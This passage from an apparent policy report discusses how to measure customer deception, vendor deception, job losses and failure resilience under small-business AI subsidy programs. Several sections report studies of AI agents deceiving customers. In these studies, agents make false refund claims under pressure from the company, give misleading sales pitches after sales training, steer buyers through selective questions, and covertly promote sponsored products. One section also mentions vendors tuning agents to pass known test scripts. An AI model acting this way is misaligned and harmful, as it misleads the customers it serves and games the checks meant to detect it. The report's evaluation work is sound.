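The paper's best-known claim is that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The 6.3 percent is Llama's gain in contests won under rejection fine-tuning, and the 14 percent is its relative rise in misleading pitches under text feedback. The rate went from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or from about 23 to about 27 of the 1,024 pitches, which could easily be chance. Detecting a difference that small would take about 36,000 pitches in each group.

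Misleading pitches became more common in all four comparisons, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. The direction is therefore probably right, even if the size is uncertain. The improvement in selling also carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons. But Qwen's misleading pitches rose by 40 to 57 percent while its sales barely improved, so an agency tracking only sales would have missed the increase.

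An agent can be trained to sell without becoming less truthful. Tannenbaum's company trained Javo, an agent it sells, partly on replies that had led to a booking or purchase and partly on 34,000 examples of keeping to a shop's catalog and policies. In a randomized trial with 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10 percent compared with no agent. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15 percent of its replies, compared with 0.56 percent for a leading general-purpose model doing the same job.

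The company also tested a version of Javo without the 34,000 examples. That version scored slightly higher on a sales benchmark (7.13 out of 10 instead of 7.01) but completed only 58 percent of tasks in a test of following store policy, compared with 73 percent for the full version. A buyer who looked only at sales scores would have had no reason to prefer the version that did better on the policy test.

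Service agents can also protect revenue by refusing customers what they are owed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes KnownLieBench, a test for this behavior in eight areas, including retail refunds, security deposits and billing disputes. The researchers first gave each of 18 models the policy and the customer's record and asked what the customer was entitled to. They scored only the cases the model got right, so that ignorance could not explain a later false statement. Then they told the model privately that the company would prefer to pay out less, without telling it to lie, and had it deal with a simulated customer.

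GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never made a false claim under this pressure, and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made one in a little over half of the cases, and the average across all 18 models was about a quarter. These rates show that two firms can give similar instructions to similar-looking agents and one agent will mislead customers far more often than the other. They don't predict what will happen at a heating company, because the customers and the pressure were artificial. A program needs results for each product, since an average for "AI agents" may be of little use.

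### What enforcement catches

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, has brought a series of cases against companies that sell AI tools to other businesses. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which had marketed conversational AI as a replacement for customer service staff. According to the FTC (2025), the company made false promises about growth, earnings and refunds, and some buyers lost as much as $250,000. The settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the operators had to pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the full amount. The FTC says the conduct began in February 2023 or earlier, at least two and a half years before the complaint.

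Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms sold small businesses a service called "Active Listening", which supposedly targeted advertisements using conversations picked up by smart devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of email lists resold at a markup. The three companies will pay $930,000 under orders that the FTC (2026) made final in August. accessiBe had to pay $1 million over claims that its AI plug-in could make any website meet accessibility guidelines. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe presented third-party reviews as independent opinions without disclosing its links to the reviewers.

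According to the law firm DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), the FTC filed 13 cases about false or unsupported AI claims between the start of 2024 and May 2026, and seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses. Enforcement is therefore much better evidence of deception by AI vendors than of deception of a firm's customers. None of the cases above involved a small firm's own AI agent misleading a caller.

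No good estimate exists of the share of harm that enforcement reaches, but for customer deception it must be tiny. The FTC brought thirteen AI cases in under two and a half years, or five or six a year. Suppose AI agents misquoted prices at 4,000 of the 100,000 businesses that the US Small Business Administration hopes to reach with its credits. If the FTC devoted all its AI cases to those businesses, it would reach fewer than two in a thousand of them each year. In practice it would probably reach none, because a federal agency is unlikely to sue over a $30 overcharge on a boiler repair.

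The share is larger for vendor deception, since one case can cover all of a vendor's customers, but it depends on which vendors the FTC pursues. In Senate testimony, the FTC (2026) listed fraud, price transparency and online subscriptions that quietly drain customers' money among its priorities. Other priorities would have produced different cases. In December 2025 the agency also withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, because it now thought the legal theory was too broad. The number of cases can therefore fall even if vendors deceive their customers just as often.

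### Test calls

A more direct way to measure whether firms deceive customers is to call them. In a test call, someone posing as a customer follows a fixed script and records the answers. For Marlow, the caller might say that her boiler keeps losing pressure and give its make and age. She would then ask what a call-out costs, whether the price includes the first hour of work, whether she would get her deposit back if she canceled two days ahead, and whether she is talking to a person.

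The program needs a record of the correct answers for each firm. The simplest way to get one is to collect every applicant's price list and terms when it applies, whether or not it later receives support. Assessors then check the answers in the call transcripts against this record, without knowing which firms received support. They should record how much money each false answer would cost the caller, because a wrong opening time matters less than a wrong price.

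The script should include requests that the firm has a reason to refuse. An agent may quote the call-out price correctly and still mislead a caller who wants her deposit back. *KnownLieBench* also includes cases in which refusal is correct, and the script should too. Otherwise assessors might count every refusal as deception, and an agent that refunded everyone who asked would get the best score.

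Suppose a program makes 500 test calls to firms that adopted an AI receptionist and 500 to comparison firms where people answer the phone. Callers hear a false statement in 50 of the calls to adopters (10 percent) and 30 of the calls to comparison firms (6 percent), a difference of 4 percentage points. If every call were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 0.6 to 7.4 points, and the program could conclude that adopters mislead callers more often.

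But the program probably called some adopters more than once. If it called 50 adopters ten times each, it has to account for calls to the same firm being similar. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the 500 calls give about as much information as 263 independent ones, and the interval runs from 0.6 points lower to 8.6 points higher. The program can then no longer say that the agents are worse than people, but it hasn't shown that they are as good.

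| Firms called on each side | Calls per firm | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.6 to 7.4 points |
| 250 | 2 | 0.5 to 7.5 points |
| 50 | 10 | −0.6 to 8.6 points |
| 20 | 25 | −2.2 to 10.2 points |

Making more calls to the same firms adds little precision. With 50 firms on each side and a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand calls to each firm would be no more informative than 500 independent calls per side. Calling more firms works better but costs more, because each firm needs its own answer key. If a key takes an hour to prepare and a call takes 20 minutes to make and score, at $60 an hour, then 1,000 calls cost about $26,000 when spread over 100 firms, $50,000 over 500 firms, and $80,000 over 1,000 firms. The middle option is probably the best value, since its interval is almost as narrow as the most expensive option's.

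Firms that use the same vendor's agent may also give similar answers, and the table does not reflect this. If 40 of the 50 adopters use one product, a single faulty update could put false statements into most of the calls. The program should spread its calls across vendors and publish the results for each product. It should also repeat the calls after major updates, because a vendor that keeps training its agent on successful bookings creates the same kind of pressure that El and Zou studied.

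#### What a script can't find

A fixed script makes firms comparable, but it detects only the kinds of deception its writers thought of. A vendor that learns the script can also tune its agent to pass the test. Testers can make this harder by changing the callers' names, addresses and boilers from call to call, while keeping the facts that determine the right answer the same.

An agent can also mislead without saying anything false. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a simulated shopping assistant that steers buyers by choosing which questions to ask. If the platform earns more from one product, the assistant asks about the feature that product does well on. The buyer answers truthfully, and the assistant recommends the product that best fits the answers, although the buyer may care more about something it never asked about. Marlow's agent could do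 the same by asking only how old a boiler is and then suggesting a replacement to someone who needs a $40 valve. To catch this, the program can give its callers a problem with a known best solution and record what the agent recommends.

A test call also ends before the firm bills the customer, so checking the final price requires a test purchase, in which the tester books the job, pays for it and compares the invoice with the quote. This is easy with an online shop, where the tester can also return the goods to see whether the firm honors its refund policy. Testing a heating company requires a house, a faulty boiler and at least the $120 call-out fee, so a program could afford dozens of test purchases but probably not a thousand. Even dozens could show whether firms tend to honor the prices their agents quote.

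### Human staff as the baseline

In the example, callers to adopters hear a false statement in 10 percent of calls. Without the calls to comparison firms, a newspaper could fairly report that subsidized AI misleads one caller in ten. But the comparison calls show that people misled 6 percent of callers. Receptionists forget price changes, guess, and sometimes say whatever will close the sale. Marketing companies, not a faulty chatbot, produced the sales pitches and answers to customers' questions that allegedly misled Cox Media's clients. A program that expected an AI agent to make no false statements might withdraw one that is more truthful than the staff it replaced.

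Data on how often human staff mislead customers is hard to find. In Tannenbaum's trial, auditors read 1,000 conversations between customers and human sales staff without knowing that the staff were human, but the published comparison of unsupported claims covers only the two AI agents. Comparing two AI products can help a buyer choose between them, but it can't show whether customers were better off before either was introduced. A program that makes its own test calls to comparison firms would produce a figure that hardly anyone else has.

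The comparison has to be with staff at other firms. After Marlow installs its agent, the two remaining phone workers may take only the calls that the agent passes on, which are likely to be the difficult ones. Their error rate would then rise even if they were just as careful as before.

Some callers would not have reached a person at all before. Marlow's staff used to answer 70 of the 100 daily calls, and at a 6 percent error rate they would have misled about four callers a day. The firm now answers 90 calls, and at a 10 percent error rate it misleads nine callers. The error rate rises by two-thirds, but the number of misled callers more than doubles because the firm also answers 20 more calls. Those 20 callers used to get no answer and now get one that is usually right, so whether the change is an improvement depends on how much the errors harm callers. Test callers should ring at random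 times, including evenings, and record unanswered calls separately so that the program can report false statements per answered call and per attempted call.

### Complaint, refund and chargeback rates

Firms and payment companies already record complaints, refunds and chargebacks, so tracking them is much cheaper than making test calls. A chargeback is a card payment that a bank reverses after the cardholder disputes it. The program should report all three as rates per transaction.

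Complaints come only from customers who notice deception, and sometimes few do. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two randomized experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine, 22.4 percent of participants picked a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2 percent did, and only 22.3 percent of its users said they had noticed any bias. With a chatbot instructed to hide its intentions, 40.7 percent picked a sponsored book and 14.6 percent noticed bias.

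Refund rates would not have revealed the steering either. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded did so no more often than the others. The share keeping their book fell, by about 5 percentage points, only after the researchers told them about the sponsorship. The books were cheap, and the experiment tested steering, which customers find harder to notice than a wrong price. A caller who was quoted $90 will eventually see a bill for $120. Complaint rates therefore work better for detecting misquoted prices than for detecting hidden AI, biased advice or wrongly refused refunds.

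The number of complaints a firm gets also depends on how much its customers trust it. Among the 11 models in *KnownLieBench* that made false claims most often, simulated customers who started with low trust caught 72 percent of the false claims, while those who started with high trust caught 32 percent. The models made false claims about equally often to both groups. If real customers behave similarly, a trusted firm could mislead people as often as its less trusted competitors and receive less than half as many complaints.

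Tannenbaum's trial shows how much a complaint rate can leave out. Visitors offered Javo complained slightly less often (0.18 complaints per 1,000 visitors) than those offered no agent (0.20). About 452,000 visitors talked to Javo, typically in conversations of eight messages. If half of those messages were Javo's, an unsupported-claim rate of 0.15 percent implies roughly 2,700 unsupported claims. The 5.6 million visitors in the Javo group made only about 1,000 complaints of any kind. Many of the claims may have been harmless, but the complaint rate did not reveal them.

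Dividing complaints by all visitors makes the problem worse, because only about 8 percent of visitors used the agent. The trial's safety limit allowed complaints to rise by 0.05 per 1,000 visitors. If the whole increase came from people who had talked to the agent, their complaint rate could have roughly quadrupled, from 0.20 to about 0.82 per 1,000, without breaching the limit. A program should count complaints per customer who dealt with the AI, so firms have to record which customers did.

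Refund rates can fall when deception rises. If Marlow's agent wrongly tells customers that their deposits are non-refundable, the firm pays fewer refunds and its refund rate improves. The number of refund requests and the share the firm refuses are better measures, and an auditor can check a sample of the refusals against the firm's terms. Chargebacks have the advantage that a bank decides them, not the firm. But some come from dishonest customers, and they exist only for card payments, so a firm paid mainly by invoice and bank transfer will have almost none. None of these measures counts a person who gave up after the agent wrongly said that her boiler was beyond repair, because she never paid the firm.

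### Checking what vendors promise

Vendor deception is easier to measure, because vendors usually make their claims in writing and to many buyers at once. An auditor can test a claim under the conditions in which the buyer would use the product. Workado advertised that its tool could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98 percent accuracy. The National Law Review reports that independent tests on general text found 53 percent accuracy, which is hardly better than guessing. According to the FTC, the model behind the tool could classify only academic writing effectively, so a test on academic papers might have supported the claim.

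A small test can catch gross exaggeration. A tool that is right 98 percent of the time should classify about 29 of 30 sample texts correctly, and one that is right 53 percent of the time about 16. A program could have found the problem in an afternoon, before any firm spent a voucher on the product. But it would take several hundred calls to find out whether a phone agent quotes the right price 98 percent of the time, as advertised, or only 95 percent.

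Audits don't cover what a salesperson says on the phone or what a vendor shows in a prepared demonstration. They also can't test a promise about the future, such as Air AI's refund guarantee, until someone asks for the money. So the program also needs to hear from the firms that bought the tools. Six months after each purchase, it could ask what the vendor had promised, whether the product did it, and whether the vendor had refused a refund. Owners have less reason to hide this than to hide their own false quotes, but some will be embarrassed. Others will worry that they'll have to return the grant if they admit the tool doesn't work, so the program should promise in advance not to ask for it back for that reason.

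Cancellations are another clue to deception. BT will know how many firms leave when the six-month discount on its AI Receptionist ends. Some will leave because the price has doubled and others because the product disappointed them, so the number alone is weak evidence of deception.

Measuring vendor deception requires a baseline, as measuring customer deception does, because sellers of ordinary software mislead small firms too. *Toast gets sued by the FTC* (Hawley, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FTC, six state attorneys general and two cities sued Toast, which sells payment systems to restaurants, alleging that it hid fees and didn't deliver the customer support it promised. Toast disputes the allegations. The British package includes discounted accounting software as well as AI products. If the government asked buyers of both the same questions about broken promises, cancellations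 and refused refunds, it could learn whether AI vendors mislead small firms more often than other software companies do.

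## Measuring job losses inside and outside subsidized firms

Lost jobs should be easier to count than misled customers, because employers already tell the tax office whom they employ. But revenue per worker, a common measure of success, goes up when a firm dismisses people.

Pine Ledger is an invented bookkeeping firm with ten staff and a turnover of $1 million, or $100,000 per worker. It uses a subsidy to buy an AI tool that reads invoices, and the owner dismisses two people. Clients pay the same fees, so turnover per worker rises to $125,000 and the program can report a 25 percent productivity gain.

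| What Pine Ledger does | Turnover | Staff | Turnover per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000,000 | 10 | $100,000 |
| Dismisses two people | $1,000,000 | 8 | $125,000 |
| Keeps everyone and sells a quarter more | $1,250,000 | 10 | $125,000 |
| Hires two people and grows in proportion | $1,200,000 | 12 | $100,000 |

When firms are scored on turnover per employee, a ten-person firm that dismisses two people and keeps its sales steady gets the same score as one that keeps everyone and sells a quarter more. Hiring two people doesn't improve the score. An agency could avoid this by publishing turnover and headcount separately, which would require no extra data because it needs both to calculate the ratio.

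"Jobs created or maintained" also hides the loss, because it leaves out jobs that were cut. Pine Ledger would report eight jobs maintained. If the agency published the starting headcount beside the final one, readers would see that the firm went from ten jobs to eight. Only a comparison with similar unsubsidized firms could show whether the tool eliminated two jobs or saved eight by keeping the firm in business against cheaper competitors.

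### What to take from payroll records

Dismissal is only the most visible of several ways a firm can cut the work of two people. A program therefore needs data on headcount, hours, pay, departures, entry-level hiring and payments to contractors. It should collect these data monthly from both supported and comparison firms, starting at least a year before the award.

| How Pine Ledger cuts the work of two people | What its records show |
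|---|---|
| Dismisses two employees | Headcount, hours and total pay fall, with two departures |
| Cuts everyone's week from 40 hours to 32 | Hours fall by a fifth, and headcount stays at ten |
| Doesn't replace two people who resign | Headcount falls, but both departures look voluntary |
| Cancels a plan to hire two trainees | Nothing changes |
| Ends its contracts with two freelancers | Payroll doesn't change, and payments to contractors fall |

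Hours are often the hardest item to get, because many payroll tax files record pay but not hours. The program may have to ask firms for their hours or use total pay as a rough substitute. Reports from firms may contain errors like those Japanese officials found.

Average pay is misleading because it can rise when a firm dismisses its lower-paid workers. If the two people Pine Ledger dismisses earned $30,000 each and the other eight earn $50,000 each, average pay rises almost 9 percent, from $46,000 to $50,000, although nobody gets a raise. Total pay falls 13 percent, from $460,000 to $400,000.

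For each departure, the program should record whether the firm dismissed the person and whether anyone took over the job within, say, six months. This would show when owners cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. Canceled hires are harder to detect, because a trainee who never joined has no record. The program can find that loss only by comparing how many entry-level staff supported firms and comparison firms hire.

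Payroll records can understate or overstate job losses when firms use contractors. They won't show the loss if Pine Ledger replaces freelancers with the tool, and they will exaggerate the loss if it dismisses two bookkeepers and hires them back as freelancers. The firm's accounts can help, but they may list the AI subscription and the freelancers' fees on the same line. The program should ask for the two amounts separately. Otherwise, a firm that switches its spending from freelancers to AI will seem not to have cut anything.

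### Following the people who leave

When Pine Ledger dismisses its two bookkeepers, its records show their departures but not what happens to them afterward. One may find a similar job within a week while the other is out of work for a year.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports Goldman Sachs's finding that AI layoffs add about five weeks to a job search and hit workers aged 35 and over hardest. A program could check this for the firms it subsidizes. It would make a fixed list of everyone on the payroll on the day a firm applied, then use tax and benefit records to measure each person's weeks without work and their earnings one and three years later. It would make a matching list of staff at comparison firms.

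The agency has to draw up the list of workers when the firm applies, because a list made after the tool is in place would leave out people who have already lost their jobs. The program also needs a legal basis for looking up workers, as it does for firms.

### Finland's technology grants

The best evidence on subsidized technology and jobs is encouraging and comes from Finnish manufacturing. Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2022), in *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand*, studied grants that regional offices gave between 1994 and 2018, mostly to small and medium-sized firms. A typical grant was €100,000 toward a computer-controlled cutting machine, often combined with a robot or software.

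The researchers compared grant winners with rejected applicants, which had also been planning to invest. They followed both groups from five years before the application to five years after it. They measured changes relative to the third year before the application, when firms were unlikely to have begun adjusting to the grant. Investment and employment had moved in parallel in the two groups before the application.

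Officials had not scored the applications, so the researchers could not compare firms on either side of a cut-off score. Instead, a machine-learning model estimated each firm's chance of winning from the officials' written evaluations, and the researchers adjusted for that chance when comparing winning and losing firms.

Winning a grant raised employment by 23 percent and revenue by about 30 percent. Each €100,000 in grants led to about 2.3 more jobs over five years. The researchers found no change in revenue per worker, in the share of revenue going to wages or in how educated the staff were. An agency that tracked only revenue per worker would have concluded that the grants had no effect.

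The rejected firms are not a perfect comparison. The offices turned down only about 15 percent of applications, often because they expected the grant to make little difference, so part of the 23 percent may reflect officials' skill at picking projects. But the researchers got similar results when they compared winners with matched firms that had not applied and when they used a change in the size limit for priority firms. The main analysis left out firms that did not exist for all eleven years, but the results held when the researchers included them.

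The grants probably created jobs because most firms used the machines to grow. In 91 percent of the projects, the application described new products, new markets or some other kind of growth. A piston maker, for example, bought a cutting machine and a robot to make larger and better pistons than its old equipment could produce. Technology that lets a firm make the same thing more cheaply is more likely to replace workers. Few of the Finnish projects were of that kind, and there is some evidence that their job gains were smaller.

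Hirvonen and colleagues say that their results don't directly apply to digitization, office technology or the future, and an AI agent at Marlow Heating involves all three. It does work that the phone staff already did, but it also answers 20 more calls a day, which could bring in enough repairs to keep another technician busy. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of US Census Bureau data, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one function in the winter of 2025–26, and that most of these used it in three functions or fewer, with sales among the most common. Such uses probably resemble the piston maker's robot at some firms and replace staff at others.

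A program could find out by copying another part of the Finnish study, in which researchers sorted more than 42,000 grant applications by type and purpose, about half by hand and the rest by machine. An AI subsidy program could ask each applicant what the tool is for, sort the answers before any results arrive, and report jobs separately for firms that wanted to do something new and firms that wanted to do the same work with less labor. Some applicants would give the answer they think officials prefer, so the program should also check which tasks the tool took over.

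### What payroll records show about AI so far

Two large studies of generative AI appear to contradict each other. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyze payroll records from ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They find no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

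Since November 2022, employment of young workers has fallen by about 11 percent in the most exposed occupations and risen by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. The 19 percent figure is the gap between the two groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), not the share of jobs lost. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers and employers about AI chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The first version of their study covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. Two years after ChatGPT launched, adoption had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent. The result also held for early-career jobs and intensive users.

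The Danish researchers knew who had adopted chatbots, but their results don't cover tools released after late 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have data up to mid-2026, but they know only how exposed each occupation is to AI, not whether the employer uses it. They describe their results as patterns, not proof that AI is the cause. The gap they found shrinks when they account for education, part of the trend began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data.

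Other researchers blame interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022. *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review published by Brookings, describes a study that found job postings in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. Rates are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Studies that observe adoption directly also disagree. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) combines records of when firms adopted AI coding tools with purchasing cycles set in advance, so that the timing of adoption depends less on a firm's hiring plans. Large adopters hired fewer early-career workers from outside, but departures did not increase. By contrast, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research finding that firms that adopted GitHub's coding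 assistant hired more junior software engineers.

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked AI spending at 21,559 American firms to workforce records. Employment grew by about 10 percent after adoption at the heaviest spenders and did not change significantly at light spenders. The data come from Ramp, which provides company cards and bill payment, and many of the adopters were fast-growing firms backed by venture capital that would probably have hired quickly anyway. The same self-selection weakens the Korean voucher results, and it makes the 10 percent figure a poor guide to how a subsidy would affect a bookkeeper.

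Small firms have had less attention. The payroll company Gusto studied more than 400,000 small businesses and found that the share of their work exposed to AI hardly changed between January 2023 and November 2025. Because Gusto measured what kinds of jobs the firms have, not which firms bought AI, its study could easily miss job losses at the minority that bought AI.

If subsidized firms behave like the coding firms or ADP's employers, a program will find few extra dismissals but fewer junior hires. Detecting the drop in hiring would take a large sample. Suppose firms like Pine Ledger hire a trainee every other year on average, and the tool cuts this by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4 hires per firm per year. If hires happen roughly at random, detecting the drop with 80 percent power takes about 700 firms in each group.

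The business cycle is another reason for a long follow-up. Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. If that happens again, an evaluation that ends after two good years will miss most of the losses. A program that keeps its list of firms and workers can measure job losses again in the next recession, when the comparison group will matter even more because firms without AI will be cutting jobs too.

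### Losses at competitors

A subsidized firm can take customers from unsubsidized ones, which economists call business stealing, and the unsubsidized firms may lose jobs as a result. Marlow's agent answers 20 calls a day that the staff used to miss. Some of those callers used to try another heating company.

Suppose half the heating firms in a town get subsidized agents, and every firm starts with 20 employees. Each subsidized firm cuts one phone job and hires one technician for its extra repairs. Each unsubsidized firm loses enough work that it lets one technician go. The evaluator has figures from similar towns where no firm got an agent.

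| Firms | Employees per firm |
|---|---|
| In towns with no subsidized agents | 20 |
| Supported, in the town with agents | 20 |
| Unsupported, in the town with agents | 19 |
| All firms in the town with agents | 19.5 |

The program created no jobs at supported firms and reduced employment in the town by half a job per firm. An evaluator who compares supported with unsupported firms in the same town would instead find that it created one job per supported firm, because the unsupported firms lost jobs as a result of the program. A perfect lottery among the town's firms would give the same wrong answer. A pipeline design has the same weakness if the late joiners are local competitors.

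Two-stage randomization solves this by drawing lots twice. The first draw sets the share of firms in each town that will be offered support, which is zero in some towns. The second draw picks the firms. The evaluator can then measure job losses at competitors by comparing unsupported firms in the supported towns with firms in the towns with no support. Comparing all firms in the two kinds of town gives the net effect on jobs.

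#### French job seekers and Chinese shops

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used this design in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* to test intensive job-search help for French graduates who had been unemployed for at least six months. They randomly assigned each of 235 local areas to offer the help to none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of its eligible job seekers. After eight months, graduates offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than eligible graduates in the same areas who were not offered it. But the graduates not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than graduates in areas without the program, so most of the apparent gain reflected their worse outcomes. The research network J-PAL reports that the difference between the two groups within the same areas had disappeared after 12 months.

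The 2.1-point loss is only weakly significant. Losses should have been larger in areas where more people got help, but the study could not show this, possibly because it was too small. Displacement was strongest where jobs were scarce, which is another reason to expect an AI program to do more harm in a downturn.

Cai and Szeidl (2022), in *Indirect Effects of Access to Finance*, did the same with firms in 78 local markets in one Chinese city. These markets were clusters of shops and service businesses with about nine employees per business. In 37 markets, a loan officer visited 80 percent of the firms every month for a year to explain a new bank loan and help with the application. The officer visited half the firms in 10 markets and none in the other 31.

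The visits raised a firm's sales by about 10 percent and its employment by about 7.5 percent. If all of a firm's competitors were visited, its sales fell by about 8.6 percent and its employment by about 6.6 percent. In a market where 80 percent of firms got visits, employment at an unvisited firm would fall by about 5.3 percent (0.8 times 6.6). A visited firm would gain 7.5 percent and lose 5.3 percent, so its employment would rise by about 2.2 percent. Employment across the whole market would rise by about 0.7 percent, roughly a tenth of the 7.5 percent difference between visited and unvisited firms that a lottery within that market would have measured.

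The estimated loss of 6.6 percent is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of about 14 percent to a gain of about 1 percent. The evidence that competitors lost sales is somewhat stronger, and they probably could not keep losing sales and clients for long without shedding work.

Customers benefited from the competition. Firms that got visits charged about 5 percent less and had more satisfied customers, and Cai and Szeidl estimate that consumers received most of the loan program's benefit to society. Business stealing is therefore not always a reason to stop a subsidy. If Marlow wins customers because it answers the phone, callers gain even if a competitor shrinks. But customers and the competitor's staff both lose if Marlow's agent wins the business by quoting $90 for a $120 call-out. Telling these cases apart requires test calls as well as payroll records.

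#### Using the design for AI subsidies

Two-stage randomization needs separate markets. Heating repair suits it, because a firm in one town rarely takes work from a firm 100 miles away. An online translation service competes with translators everywhere, so no town would be unaffected. The number of markets also limits precision, since a program with 1,000 firms in eight towns has only eight towns to compare.

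The design can work even for vendor discounts that are open to everyone. The Chinese loan was open too, and some unvisited firms borrowed, but the researchers randomized the visits, which made firms 28 percentage points more likely to take the loan. A government could likewise send advisers to firms in some towns and not others. The help would have to be substantial, since the African program that only invited 377 firms to an information event got 18 sign-ups.

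A program that can't randomize towns can still use payroll records to check whether competitors lost jobs. It would compare unsupported firms in towns where many firms got support with unsupported firms in the same trade in towns where few did. The estimate would be rougher because towns with many applicants may have stronger economies, but it would be better than assuming that competitors lost no jobs.

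### What companies say about their own layoffs

Asking employers whether AI caused their job cuts would be much cheaper. New York State has done so since March 2025, through a checkbox on the notices that employers must file before large layoffs. No employer ticked it in the first few months. The notices apply only to private employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state, so Marlow and Pine Ledger would never file one.

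In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter. They would also have to report jobs they had left unfilled because of AI, which layoff notices omit. The Senate referred the bill to committee. Even if Congress passes it, most firms in small-business programs would likely be too small to report, and the figures would still depend on employers' judgment of whether AI was the cause.

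The most widely quoted count, by Goldman Sachs economists, is 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, explains that this includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The count averages about 5,000 layoffs a month, while Goldman's model put AI's net drag on employment at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. The two figures cover different periods and the model has its own errors, but if most of the loss comes from reduced hiring, a count of announced layoffs should be too low.

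The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI also varies widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 such cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of all cuts that month, and 1,265 in October. A few large announcements can account for most of a month's count, but AI's real effect on work is unlikely to have fallen by 97 percent in five months while more businesses were adopting it. Part of the drop may reflect a change in how companies explain job cuts.

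Companies have reasons to overstate AI's role in layoffs. Brookings points out that chief executives look modern and efficient when they blame AI, but careless when they admit to overhiring after the pandemic. Investors also keep asking companies how they will save money with AI, and layoffs are an easy answer.

Other employers have reasons to understate AI's role in job losses. They may fear bad publicity, a union dispute or resentment among the remaining staff. Many don't know whether AI was the cause. If Pine Ledger's owner doesn't replace a bookkeeper who resigns, the cause might be the new tool, a lost client or both. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firms over the past three years (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *Firm Data on AI*). Yet on average the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7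 percent over the next three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5 percent.

Firms in a subsidy program are more likely to understate job losses from AI than to overstate them. A small heating company has no investors to impress with AI-driven cuts, and its owner would have to tell the agency that public money had helped eliminate two jobs. The agency may not press for an answer, because reported losses would hurt it politically too.

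A program should still ask employers whether AI played a part in a departure, since asking takes little effort and the answers can help identify firms and tools to examine. It should ask when each person leaves, rather than in a yearly report, and ask the person who left the same question. The agency can then compare the answers with the payroll file. If Marlow's owner reports that AI played no part, but two of the four phone staff left within three months of the AI agent's first call and nobody replaced them, someone should phone the owner and the two former employees.

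## Measuring how firms cope when the AI fails or is withdrawn

Cutting phone staff also removes the people who could take over when the AI stops working. Marlow Heating's four phone workers used to answer 70 calls a day. Two workers and an AI agent now answer 90. When the agent is down, those two can answer about 35 a day, half as many as the firm answered before it had AI.

| Shock | What happens at Marlow | Usual warning | How long it lasts |
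|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | The agent stops answering | None | Hours, sometimes a day or more |
| Vendor collapse | The vendor goes bankrupt and shuts down its servers | Days, or none | Permanent |
| Model replaced or withdrawn | A different model runs the agent, which starts to handle calls differently | Weeks, or none | Until the firm or vendor adjusts |
| Price rise | A half-price offer ends | Months | Permanent |
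| Changed conditions | Parts cost more, but the agent still quotes the old prices | None | Until someone notices |

### Why calm months look fine

Most evaluations last a year or two, and in most years nothing goes badly wrong. If a vendor has a 3 percent chance of collapsing in any year, a one-year evaluation of its customers has a 97 percent chance of including no collapse, and a five-year evaluation still has an 86 percent chance. Adding more of its customers doesn't raise the chance of observing a collapse, because one collapse would hit them all at once.

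In months when the AI works, the firms most exposed to its failure also look better than firms with a backup. Suppose a competitor buys the same agent as Marlow but keeps a third phone worker in reserve. It has the same sales as Marlow but pays one more salary, so its profit and revenue per worker are lower. The evaluator's data will show the benefit of that third worker only if the agent fails.

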